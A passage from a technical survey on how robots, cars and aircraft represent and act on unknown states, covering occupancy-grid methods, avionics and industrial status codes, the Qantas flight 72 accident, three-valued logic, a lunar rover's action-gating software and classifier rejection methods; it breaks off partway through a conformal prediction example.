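An older philosophical argument also favors probability. Bruno de Finetti showed that people whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Walley's theory avoids this by letting people set a lower price for buying a bet than for selling it, and decline to bet at prices in between. A moving car has no equivalent option, because at every moment it either brakes or does not, though a train can come close by standing still.

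### A simulated robot that looks again

*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) tests two ways of deciding when a robot has scanned enough. The simulated robot crosses a grid map one step at a time. In the first method, it may step only when every cell its body would newly cover is certified free. Until then it scans again, up to 32 times in one place.

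The robot certifies a cell as free by adding up evidence from repeated readings. Readings average +1 for an occupied cell and −1 for a free one, with random noise of known standard deviation σ. The robot multiplies each reading by 2/σ² and adds it to the cell's total. On a map of 512 by 512 cells, it certifies a cell once the total falls to −15.47, a limit Korchi and Waga derive by dividing a 5% allowance for error equally among the 262,144 cells. At their middle noise level, σ = 0.9, a free cell needs six or seven readings on average. If the noise model is correct, the chance of a collision during a mission is at most 5%, however often the robot checks the total.

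The second method lets the robot move once the occupancy probabilities of the new cells add up to less than a set limit. On 216 missions across 12 new maps, the robot using certificates reached its goal 208 times and never collided. With the probability limit, it reached its goal 182 times and collided 27 times. It averaged 81 scans per mission with the probability limit and 188 with certificates.

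This supports requiring evidence before each move, but it does not refute the Bayesian reply. Korchi and Waga had chosen the probability limit on other maps, and the method did not weigh the harm of a collision against the burden of a scan. A stricter limit would probably have reduced collisions but required more scans. The certificate also comes from a probability model, so the useful third value here, "not yet certified", is derived from probability theory.

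### Where the reply weakens

The decision to drive on changes once the probability passes 0.002, so an error of a factor of two in the base rate is enough to change it. Outside a school at the end of the day, a citywide average could easily be wrong by more. Starting at 0.5 does not avoid the problem, because it assumes that half of all unseen cells are occupied and gives an expected loss of 250 for driving on.

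Looking first removes most of this difficulty when the loss from looking is small. With the same losses as before and a perfect sensor, looking first is the best choice for any base rate between about 0.0002 and 0.9. The prior matters most when the car cannot look, such as when it approaches the crest of a hill. An interval can at least show how much the result depends on the prior. If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.01, the expected loss from driving on is between 0.25 and 5, so the calculation does not settle whether to brake. A Bayesian could also find this by repeating the calculation with different priors, but a system that stores one prior will do so only if someone designs it to.

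Hazards outside the model are harder for every method. A grid with only "occupied" and "free" cannot represent black ice, which gives a laser beam no obstacle to hit. Each beam that passes over the ice lowers the probability of "occupied" and reduces the mass on "either", so the Dempster-Shafer interval narrows around the wrong answer. A Bayesian can add "something else" as a third possibility, as Gansch and Adee did, but its probability is again a judgement. A named unknown state is no better unless some check, such as a wheel sensor that detects slipping, can trigger it.

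Most grids treat cells and readings as independent, so they underestimate the chance of error when readings share a fault. Suppose each of two readings misses an obstacle 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, both readings miss it once in 10,000 cases. If fog causes every miss and affects both readings, they both miss it once in 100. Engineers make the same assumption of independence when they combine repeated readings with Dempster's rule. If five readings through one dirty lens each assign 0.6 to "free" and 0.4 to "either", the rule reduces the mass on "either" to 0.01, even though all five readings contain the same error.

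Korchi and Waga included this kind of error in a stress test by giving each cell a bias that persisted from one scan to the next. With certificates, the robot completed none of its 54 missions. It reached the scan limit in 52 and could not find a route in the other two. It did not collide, but the 5% bound no longer applied. A robot that simply took four scans at each position completed 30 missions and collided in seven.

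Assuming that cells are independent also distorts the risk of a whole route. If a path crosses ten cells that each have a 0.1 probability of a collision, multiplying the chances of crossing each cell safely gives a 35% chance of completing the path, or a 65% risk of collision. If the map covers the same ground with one large cell at 0.1, the risk is 10%. *Lambda-Field* (2019) avoids this by storing the expected number of collisions per unit of area, so the result does not depend on cell size. *SAFARI* (2026) applies the method to robots that inspect for risks.

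Bayesians can model such dependence directly. In Parimi, Chan and colleagues' *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty* (2026), a team of simulated robots shares a map in which neighbouring locations are correlated. When one robot finds a blocked location, the software lowers its estimate of the probability that nearby unseen locations are passable. This reduced total travel cost compared with existing methods in 96.3% of test cases. Engineers therefore do not have to assume independence. But Parimi and colleagues note that the planner's prior need not match the real environment, and their robots observe neighbouring locations without error, so the tests do not cover faulty sensors.

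The last weakness comes from how engineers connect components. To calculate the value of another look, a planner needs information about the evidence already in the map. If it receives only 0.001, it cannot distinguish the two columns of the table above. The Bayesian calculation is still correct, but the planner lacks the inputs for it.

Schumann and colleagues similarly object to merging the probabilities from several sensors, because the merged number does not show that the sensors disagreed. The objection is fair, though one of the formulas they criticise is unusually crude. It multiplies together the sensors' probabilities that the cell is free and subtracts the product from 1, so two sensors that both report 0.5 because they have not observed the cell produce a 0.75 probability of an obstacle. Adding log-odds would give a more sensible 0.5, but that number still would not show whether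 the sensors disagreed or had not observed the cell.

Engineers can easily distinguish a cell with log-odds of 0 and no observations from one with log-odds of 0 and five observations by sending the number of observations along with the probability. A named value such as "unknown" carries less detail, but the next component can use it without a model of the sensor. A planner that received both the named value and the probability with its count could weigh the consequences of its actions where the probability is reliable and use a fixed response where it is not.

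### Comparing the rules on equal terms

Whether belief masses also give better probabilities can depend on how the comparison is set up. Berlenko and Krinkin noticed that earlier comparisons had set the strength of each sensor reading separately for the two methods. In their first experiment with three simulated robots, Dempster's rule produced obstacle edges that were 12% sharper than the other method's. When they gave each reading the same strength under both methods, its edges were 22% less sharp.

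They matched the methods by choosing masses whose pignistic probability after one reading equals the Bayesian probability. For example, a hit with a weight of +2 gives 0.881, so the matching masses are (0.762, 0, 0.238). They compared the methods on three measures in each of three simulated settings, with 15 runs per setting. The Bayesian method did better on every measure in every run.

Most of the differences were small:

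| Measure | Setting | Bayesian | Dempster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells classified correctly | One robot | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Share of cells classified correctly | Three robots | 0.985 | 0.974 |
| Brier score (mean squared error, lower is better) | One robot | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Sharpness of obstacle edges | One robot | 0.147 | 0.137 |
| Sharpness of obstacle edges | Three robots | 0.314 | 0.244 |

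The standardised effect sizes range from 4.6 to 14.9, where 0.8 usually counts as large. They divide each difference by its variation between runs, which is very small in simulation, so the raw differences are a better guide. The abstract gives these as 0.001 to 0.022, but that range omits the gaps in edge sharpness with three robots, which were 0.070 with normal sensors and 0.063 with noisier ones. On laser data from two real buildings, the Bayesian method's share of correctly classified cells was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points higher.

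The result also depends on how one matches the methods. Berlenko and Krinkin repeated the single-robot test with normalised plausibility, which is the plausibility of "occupied" divided by the sum of the plausibilities of "occupied" and "free". Dempster's rule then gave sharper edges in all 15 runs, by 0.002, and accuracy was nearly equal. The paper is inconsistent on the Brier score: Dempster's rule is better by 0.008 in the results section, but the Bayesian method is better in the discussion and conclusion. The results section matches the paper's definitions, since the difference is Bayesian minus Dempster and a lower score is better.

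Berlenko and Krinkin attribute the Bayesian advantage mainly to Dempster's division by 1 − K. This seems doubtful because the division doesn't change the proportions of the three masses. The conversion to a single probability is a more likely cause. Dempster's rule multiplies the plausibilities of "occupied" and "free" across readings, just as Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods. If engineers used normalised plausibility both to match each reading's masses to its Bayesian probability and to convert the final masses, the two methods would give the same probability, apart from the effect of any cap on log-odds.

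For route planning, the choice made little difference. Berlenko and Krinkin ran a standard planner on both maps for 500 random pairs of start and goal. It found a route for 99.8% of the pairs on each map, and the median difference in clearance from obstacles was zero. They call the outcomes "functionally identical", although only 76% of the routes matched cell for cell.

They recommend log-odds for ordinary two-dimensional grids, partly because a Dempster-Shafer cell needs three numbers and log-odds with an observation count needs two. Dempster-Shafer also needs only two if the software stores two masses and calculates the third, as Lampe and colleagues do. The recommendation is still reasonable for a robot that needs only a probability for each cell.

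The study did not evaluate the interval between belief and plausibility, which Berlenko and Krinkin acknowledge is arguably the central feature of Dempster-Shafer theory. On the real data, they scored only the 13 to 14% of cells with reliable ground truth. This left out unobserved cells and cells at the edge of the explored area, where the interval is widest and a robot would have most reason to use it.

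## Carrying an unknown through signals and logic

Any representation of missing knowledge has to reach the component that acts on it. It can get lost in a sensor's message if the message only has room for a number, or in the software that combines messages into a decision if the software has no rule for a missing input. Designers of aircraft, trucks and factories partly solved the first problem decades ago by reserving part of each message for its status.

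### Status codes in aircraft, trucks and factories

Many airliners send measurements between their electronic units in a format called ARINC 429. AIM's *ARINC 429 Specification Tutorial* (2019), a guide from a maker of test equipment, describes a message, or "word", of 32 bits. A label of eight bits gives the type of data, such as airspeed, and 19 bits hold the data. Two bits can identify the source or destination, and one parity bit helps the receiver detect errors in transmission. The last two bits, numbers 30 and 31, can show the status of the source. For ordinary binary numbers, they have these meanings:

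| Bits 31 and 30 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 00 | Failure warning: a fault in the source could make the data unreliable |
| 01 | No computed data: the data are unreliable for some other reason |
| 10 | Functional test: the data are the result of a test |
| 11 | Normal operation |

Distinguishing "failure warning" from "no computed data" helps with recovery, because a navigation receiver that is out of range of its beacon has no data to send but does not need repair. The meaning of the test code depends on context. On the Airbus A330, test data count as valid on the ground and invalid in the air, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight upset* (2011).

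The codes also change with the type of data. In words that report yes-or-no conditions, 00 means normal and 11 means failure, the reverse of the codes for binary numbers. Programs often fill memory with zeros before they use it, so a faulty program that sends a word without setting its status will often send 00. That code marks a binary number as failed but a yes-or-no word as normal.

SAE J1939, a standard for data networks in trucks, buses and heavy machinery, reserves some of a measurement's possible values to report its status. In a one-byte measurement, values from 0 to 250 are readings, 254 means "error" and 255 means "not available". This saves space, but every receiver has to check for the special values before it converts the number. Fuel level, for example, is sent in steps of 0.4%, so a receiver that converts 255 without checking turns a missing reading into 102%, and the gauge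 shows a full tank.

OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, attaches a status code to each value. Two bits of the code classify the value as good, uncertain or bad, and others can give a reason, such as a sensor failure or lost communication. "Uncertain" means the value may be unsuitable for some purposes. For example, a tank-level display could reasonably show an uncertain reading, but the filling valve's controller should probably not use it.

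| | ARINC 429 (binary numbers) | SAE J1939 (one-byte measurements) | OPC UA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the status | Two bits in the word | Top of the number's range | Separate code |
| Codes for unusable data | Failure warning, no computed data | Error, not available | Bad, with a reason |
| Code for doubtful but usable data | None | None | Uncertain, with a reason |
| Time of measurement | Not in the word | Not in the measurement | Optional timestamp |
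| Meaning of all zeros | Failure | Lowest valid reading | Good |

### Rules for handling a signal

Every stored value should start as unknown and stay that way until a real reading arrives. OPC UA has a status code for this, "waiting for initial data". But its code for "good" is zero, so if a programmer forgets to set the status, the value is marked good before any reading has arrived.

A value should also expire. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 10 metres in half a second, so a report that the next 10 metres were clear is useless after that time. The receiver should set a deadline based on how fast the quantity can change, and replace the value with "unknown" if no new reading arrives in time. The sender should include the time of the measurement or a counter that increases with each new measurement, so that the receiver can detect a frozen sensor.

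Software often fills a short gap in data with the last reading or an average. This can be sensible, but the software should mark the result as an estimate. OPC UA has codes for a substituted value and for the last usable value. ARINC 429's two status bits have no code for either, so engineers would have to send that information in another data word.

When a component passes on an unknown, it should also pass on the cause. If a braking calculation fails because a wheel sensor has stopped working, the output should say that the result is unknown and identify the sensor, so that the next component can choose the right remedy.

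### Qantas flight 72

These rules help only if the source detects that something is wrong. On 7 October 2008, the flight computers on an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth twice pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots.

The aircraft had three identical units that measured its movement and the air around it. One measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift, so the flight computers lower the nose to reduce it. Two minutes before the first dive, unit 1 began to send brief false readings, or spikes, among correct ones. Many of the angle-of-attack spikes were 50.625 degrees, compared with about 2 to 3 degrees in normal cruise.

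The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The resulting data word has a proper label, a number and a status, so it looks normal to the receiver.

The unit detected errors in its inertial data, which describe the aircraft's position and motion relative to the Earth. It marked most of that data invalid and sent a fault message. But it marked most of the spikes in its air data, including angle of attack, as valid. The flight recorder intermittently showed a failure of the unit's air data for about a minute, then showed none for the next 25 minutes, although the spikes continued.

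The manufacturer had estimated that the unit's self-tests would detect 93.5% of its failures, but none of the tests checked for a value under the wrong label. One test sent a dummy pattern to the output and read it back, which checked the transmitter but not the processor that assembled the data. Another test compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch, but it needed inertial data, which the unit had already marked invalid. The ATSB concluded that this would have prevented the test from working. The test therefore raised no alarm, just as if the unit had passed. Even a failed test would only have sent a maintenance message that the pilots could not see.

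The flight computers did not rely on the flags alone. They processed the angle of attack as follows:

1. They ignored any value marked invalid.
2. They compared the three units' values 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. To control the aircraft, they used the average of units 1 and 2, and limited how fast this average could change. They did not use the middle value because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the same side of the fuselage, where the airflow could mislead both.
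4. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
5. After 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing the three values and without limiting the change.

The computers did not reject a unit for a spike shorter than a second. If another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. Airbus reproduced the first dive in simulation by averaging a spike of 50.6 degrees with unit 2's correct reading of 2.3, which gives about 26 degrees. Two protective functions then moved the elevators, the surfaces that control pitch, by a total of 10 degrees. The captain pulled back on his sidestick almost at once, but the computers' command overrode him for about 1.8 seconds.

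The dive threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The 1.2-second hold worked as a temporary unknown state. The computers stopped using unit 1 because there was evidence that it was wrong. But the state ended when the time ran out, without any new evidence that the unit was right. A deadline can safely change a value from known to unknown, but it should not change one from unknown to known. The ATSB listed several measures that, in hindsight, would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect, such as checking each input's range or limiting how fast it could change. Airbus later redesigned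 the calculation.

Comparing the three units still worked far better than the flags. It filtered out almost all the spikes on that flight, and the same unit had failed in the same way in 2006 without affecting the flight path. The ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. A confidence score from unit 1 would probably have been no better than its flag, because both depend on the unit detecting its own fault. A Bayesian estimate that used all three units and allowed for one being faulty could have rejected the spikes, but so could a simple comparison at the end of the hold.

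The aircraft's recorders also show the danger of substituting values without marking them. The quick access recorder could not store angles above 45 degrees correctly and recorded a spike of 50.625 degrees as about 5.8, which is a normal angle of attack. The main flight recorder switched to another unit whenever unit 1 marked a measurement invalid, so its inertial data looked almost clean, although it also stored a separate failure indicator. It handled angle of attack better, recording invalid data as −45 degrees, which is outside the range the units can send.

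### Combining unknowns

Once a signal arrives with its status intact, software has to combine it with others. Ordinary logic only covers "true" and "false". The American logician Stephen Kleene published a version with a third value in 1938. Its rule is that a result is true or false only if the known inputs settle it, whatever the unknown ones turn out to be:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | NOT A |
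|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | False |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True | False |
| True | False | False | True | False |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown | Unknown |
| False | False | False | False | True |

The order of the inputs doesn't affect AND or OR. "False AND unknown" is false because one false input is enough to make an AND false. "True AND unknown" is unknown because the result depends on the unknown input.

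Suppose a delivery robot has the rule "move only if the path is clear AND the brakes are healthy". Its brakes have passed a test, but its camera has stopped, so "path clear" is unknown. The table lists "unknown AND true" as unknown. The rule requires "true", so the robot stays where it is.

Now suppose a programmer writes "stop if there is an obstacle" instead. This looks equivalent, since an obstacle is simply a path that is not clear. But NOT unknown is also unknown, so the condition for stopping is not true and the robot moves. Adding the brakes to the rule does not help:

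| Path clear | Brakes healthy | "Move only if clear AND healthy" | "Stop if obstacle OR brake fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Moves | Moves |
| Unknown | True | Stays | Moves |
| True | Unknown | Stays | Moves |
| False | Unknown | Stays | Stops |

When every condition is either true or false, the two rules always give the same action. They differ when a condition is unknown, because each rule changes the robot's default action only if its condition is true, and the two defaults are opposite. The wording "stop if an obstacle is detected" is worse. A failed camera detects nothing, so "detected" is false and the logic never receives an unknown.

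Common software has the same problem. The usual computer format for decimal numbers includes a value called NaN, "not a number", for undefined results. Arithmetic on NaN generally gives NaN, but "less than" and "greater than" comparisons with it give false. If the distance to an obstacle is NaN, the instruction "brake if distance is less than 10" does nothing. In SQL, the standard language for databases, a search for speeds of at most 80 leaves out a record whose speed is missing, yet a rule that speeds must be at most 80 lets someone store that record, because the search requires the condition to be true and the rule only requires that it not be false.

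Programmers can avoid this by writing a separate response for each of the three values. Some programming languages, such as Rust, can refuse to compile a program that leaves out a case.

### When the tables lose information

Kleene's tables sometimes give "unknown" when the answer is certain. Suppose a robot needs to leave a room. If a door is open, the robot can go through the doorway. If the door is shut, it can use a corridor that the open door would block. The robot therefore has a way out if "the door is open OR the door is not open", which is always true. But if the door's position is unknown, both parts of that statement are unknown, and the tables give "unknown" for "unknown OR unknown". The tables combine only truth values, so the result doesn't reflect that both inputs describe the same door.

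Software can recover the answer by evaluating the whole formula with every combination of true and false in place of the unknowns. If every combination gives the same value, that value is the result. Otherwise, the result stays unknown.

The number of completions doubles with each unknown, so ten unknowns have 1,024 completions and 30 have more than a billion. Programs called SAT solvers can often avoid checking them one by one, but no known method is fast for every formula. The extra work is unnecessary for many safety rules. The tables give the same answer as checking every completion if each fact appears only once in the formula and the facts can vary independently. The rule about the path and the brakes meets both conditions.

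The recovered answer shows that a way out exists but not which one to take, so the robot still has to look at the door before it moves. The answer also holds only if the door is either fully open or fully shut. If the door is half open, both routes may be blocked.

### Multiplying probabilities

One advantage of a probability is that it distinguishes a path that is almost certainly clear from one that is equally likely to be clear or blocked. In Kleene's logic, both are unknown. If a late brake test leaves a 0.0001 chance of a fault, a robot that treats this like a complete lack of information may wait unnecessarily.

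To combine probabilities, however, the software needs to know how the events are related. Suppose the path is clear with probability 0.5 and the brakes are healthy with probability 0.5. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they are always true or false together, as they could be when the same power failure disables both the brakes and a gate across the path, the chance is 0.5. If one is true only when the other is false, the chance is 0. The two probabilities are therefore compatible with any answer from 0 to 0.5. Kleene's "unknown" needs no assumption about dependence, but it is less informative.

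Multiplying probabilities without keeping track of what they describe can give the wrong answer. If "the door is open" and "the door is not open" each have a probability of 0.5, a program that treats them as independent calculates the chance that at least one is true as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The right answer is 1. A Bayesian would not make this mistake, because probability theory requires the two probabilities to add up to 1.

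The full Bayesian solution stores a probability for every combination of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts require 1,023 numbers, and each added fact roughly doubles that count, just as it doubles the work of checking every completion. Engineers can store fewer numbers by specifying which facts affect each other, but they then have to get those relationships right.

### A lunar robot with three-valued facts

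A recent design for a lunar robot uses both of the delivery robot's rules, but for different actions. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulate a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an outpost near the Moon's south pole. A foundation model, a large AI model trained for general use, plans the work. Nobody can verify its plans in advance, so separate software decides which proposed actions the rover may carry out.

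This software stores each of about 360 facts as true, false or unknown. At the start, it marks a fact as true or false only if trusted sources support it, such as a survey of the site. The inventory record may be wrong, so the planner can use it as a guess, but it never changes the stored facts. The planner's own claims do not change them either. The software updates a fact in only two ways:

- When a sensor observes the fact, the software stores what the sensor found.
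- After an action, the software checks physical evidence for each intended effect. If the evidence confirms the effect, it records that the effect happened, and if the evidence refutes it, it records the opposite. If the evidence is inconclusive, the fact becomes unknown, even if it was known before.

If the rover puts down a crate outside its camera's view, for example, the software does not assume that the crate is in place.

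A precondition is a fact that must be true for an action to work. When a precondition is unknown, the software's response depends on whether the rover can undo the action. The software allows a reversible action unless a precondition is known to be false. For example, the rover may reach for a spare part where the inventory lists it, because it would only lose time if the shelf were empty. If the attempt fails, the rover must check the unknown facts with its sensors before relying on them again.

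An irreversible action requires every precondition to be known to be true. The simulation has two such actions. Removing a module from equipment that is switched on damages the connector and needs permission from Earth. Handing over cargo locks it in place. If a precondition is unknown, the software calculates the quickest set of observations that would settle it in time. Reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds, and a request to Earth takes about five minutes and must finish before Earth sets. If no observations can settle the question in time, the rover stops and reports which action it could not take.

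In Kleene's terms, the software combines the preconditions with AND. It requires "true" for irreversible actions and only "not false" for reversible ones.

Huang and colleagues prove that the rover never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, no matter how bad the planner or the inventory record is. The stored facts are correct at the start, and each update adds either a correct value or "unknown", so any fact stored as true is true. The proof assumes that sensors and conclusive evidence are always right, that actions change only what the designers listed, and that nothing changes between the last reading and the action. A sensor like unit 1 on the Qantas flight would violate the first assumption.

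The tests compared this method with two simpler ones. The permissive method allowed any action whose preconditions were not known to be false. The strict method required every precondition to be known true, even for reversible actions. In 21,000 simplified trials with perfect sensors, neither the new method nor the strict one took an irreversible action when a precondition was false. The permissive method did so in about 7% of trials. Across all its trials in this set of tests, including those with sensor errors, it did so in 2,033 trials. In 1,405 of these, the false precondition had not been checked, and in 616 an inconclusive check had left it unknown.

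The team also ran a detailed physical simulation with a real foundation model as the planner. In 58 runs of the new method, the planner proposed an irreversible action with an unknown precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The software blocked all 23. In 36 runs of the permissive method, the software carried out all 21 similar proposals, eight of which had a false precondition. In six of those eight cases, the rover transferred cargo to a stand that was already occupied, and the cargo ended up on the ground.

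On the nine harder missions, with three runs each, the methods compared as follows:

| | New method | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of 27 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median mission time (seconds) | 991 | 1,098 | 801 |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

The strict method's extra caution did not make it safer, and in some of the simplified trials it got stuck. The rover needed empty jaws to read a serial plate, but it could not put down what it was holding until it knew a surface was free. The new method was slower than the permissive one, mostly because the rover had to get into position for observations. In one delivery, it had to put down its cargo, read the plate and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes, although the reading itself took 5.7 seconds.

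Conventional procedures, which engineers write in advance, were better for routine deliveries, taking a median of under 8 minutes compared with 20 for the new method. But until engineers revised them, these procedures completed none of the seven missions with unexpected complications, while the new method succeeded in 20 of 21 runs.

Huang and colleagues classify actions as reversible or irreversible by their intended effects, which overlooks accidents. Picking up an object counts as reversible, but the rover sometimes dropped objects and could not pick anything up from the ground. Five runs of the new method failed this way. None violated the guarantee, because it covers only the two actions that the designers had labelled irreversible.

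The researchers also tested the assumption that the simulated sensors are always right. Of 5,537 sensor values, 40 (0.7%) were wrong. In simplified trials, the new method took no irreversible action on a false precondition at error rates up to 2%. It took such an action in 2 of 1,000 trials at a 5% error rate and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. Those trials treated each error as independent, and the team has not yet tested errors that affect several readings at once, such as those caused by a shadow across the camera.

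## Getting an unknown out of a learned model

The lunar rover's software could mark a fact as unknown because its designers gave every fact three possible values. Robots and cars often interpret camera images with a neural network, a program whose internal numbers engineers adjust until its outputs match labelled examples. A network that sorts objects into classes usually has no output for an object outside those classes, so engineers have to add an "unknown" output or use the network's other outputs to infer that an object is unknown.

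### Why a classifier always picks a class

Suppose engineers train a classifier on vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles. For each image, the network computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

A deer steps onto the road, and the network scores it 4 for vehicle, 1 for pedestrian and 0.5 for bicycle. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028. They add up to 1 because the formula divides all the probability among the three trained classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities would be the same if all three scores were lower by 9 and every class matched poorly.

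Calibration does not solve this. When a calibrated classifier outputs 0.93, it is right about 93% of the time, but only on the kinds of objects it was calibrated on. Suppose it outputs 0.93 for 1,000 familiar objects and is right about 930 of them. If it also outputs 0.93 for 100 deer, which were not in the calibration images, it gets all of them wrong, and its accuracy falls to about 930 of 1,100, or 85%. Engineers often calibrate by temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on familiar images. Dividing by 2 lowers the deer's "vehicle" probability to 0.72, but the three probabilities still add up to 1.

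A model's confidence can even rise as inputs move further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top scores almost always keeps growing. For example, if two classes have scores of 0.2 and 0.1 times the multiplier, the confidence is 0.73 at a multiplier of 10 and 0.99995 at 100. Neither temperature scaling nor a rule that rejects low-confidence predictions can detect such inputs.

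The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) also argues that simple examples with magnified inputs are a misleading guide to how deep networks behave on complex tasks. Softmax confidence often falls on unfamiliar photographs, but the formula does not guarantee that it will.

### Rejecting an uncertain answer

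The oldest remedy is a reject rule that C. K. Chow developed in 1957 and 1970. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a refusal to answer has a loss of c, which is less than 0.5. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should reject the input when p is at most 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so the classifier accepts the deer as a vehicle.

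When some mistakes are worse than others, the classifier should reject if the expected loss from answering is at least c, the loss from rejecting. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) sets out this general form. Suppose an object is a lamp post with probability 0.97 and a pedestrian with probability 0.03. If mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post has a loss of 100 and taking a second look has a loss of 1, answering "lamp post" has an expected loss of 3, so the system should look again even though the object is 97% likely to be a lamp post.

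Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) observes that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. With c = 0.2, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. The paper's method trains a yes-or-no classifier for each class and rejects an input if every answer is no. This allows "none of these" as a result, but rejecting a deer still depends on the vehicle classifier answering no, and it was trained without any deer.

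The rule works best on confusion between known classes, such as when the model assigns an object a 0.5 probability of being a pedestrian and 0.5 of being a bicycle. An unfamiliar object only sometimes causes that kind of confusion.

### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

Open-set recognition makes rejection part of the task. The system has to sort familiar objects and reject everything else, including kinds that were absent from its training. One method, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class after training. In simplified form, it works as follows:

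1. For each class, engineers record how far the network's outputs for training examples typically lie from the class average.
2. For a new object, the software calculates a weight w from 0 to 1 for each leading class, which is higher the more unusual the object would be as a member of that class.
3. It multiplies each class's score by 1 − w and adds the amount removed to the score for "unknown".
4. It applies softmax to all the scores, including the new one.

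If the network's outputs for the deer are unusual for a vehicle, with w = 0.8, the vehicle score falls from 4 to 0.8 and "unknown" receives a score of 3.2, which gives it a probability of 0.79. If the outputs resemble those for a typical vehicle, with w = 0.1, "unknown" receives a probability of only 0.04.

Out-of-distribution detection, a closely related approach, calculates a single score for unfamiliarity and compares it with a threshold. An energy-based score uses the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, which keeps the overall level of the class scores that softmax discards. It is 4.08 for the deer's original scores and would be −4.92 if each of those scores were 9 lower. Other methods use the network's features, the numbers in its last layers that summarise an image. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance from an object's features to the nearest class average, adjusted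 for how much the features normally vary. It relies on unfamiliar objects having unusual features.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how that assumption fails. They trained a network on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis method could identify dogs as unfamiliar. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it computed for the two largely overlapped. The method scored 0.537 on AUROC, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one.

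AUROC does not give the error rates at a particular threshold, but engineers can roughly estimate them by assuming that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow normal distributions with the same spread. Under that assumption, if they accept false alarms on 5% of familiar images, a detector with an AUROC of 0.537 misses about 93% of unfamiliar ones, and even one with an AUROC of 0.95 misses about 25%.

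The dog test is deliberately hard, but Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although no real detector would have the unfamiliar ones in advance. The classifier still could not fully separate the two on the harder image sets. Using only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image could make detection worse for another.

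They also object to using uncertainty about the label as a sign of unfamiliarity. A blurred cat can be hard to classify without being unfamiliar, and a model trained without dogs can confidently label one "cat". They argue that larger models, more data and an added "unseen" class do not remove this mismatch. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class does prevent the arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data that Hein and colleagues described. That proof does not cover the dogs, which were close to the training data.

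A Bayesian would add a class for "something else", as Gansch and Adee did, and calculate how probable the observed features are under each class. But an ordinary classifier doesn't model how likely an image is, and some models that do assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label, even if the underlying network is poor. Engineers choose an error rate α and take n labelled objects that they did not use in training. They measure how badly each object fits its true class, sort the measurements from lowest to highest, and use the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. For a new object, the set includes every label whose measurement is no higher than the limit.

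Suppose α is 0.1, there are 19 calibration objects, and the measure of fit is the distance from an object's features to a class average. The sorted distances are:

0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 3.0

The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the limit is 2.4. Four new objects could give these results:

| Object | Distance to vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle | Prediction set | Reasonable response |
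|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 0.8, 5.1, 4.2 | Vehicle | Use the rules for vehicles |
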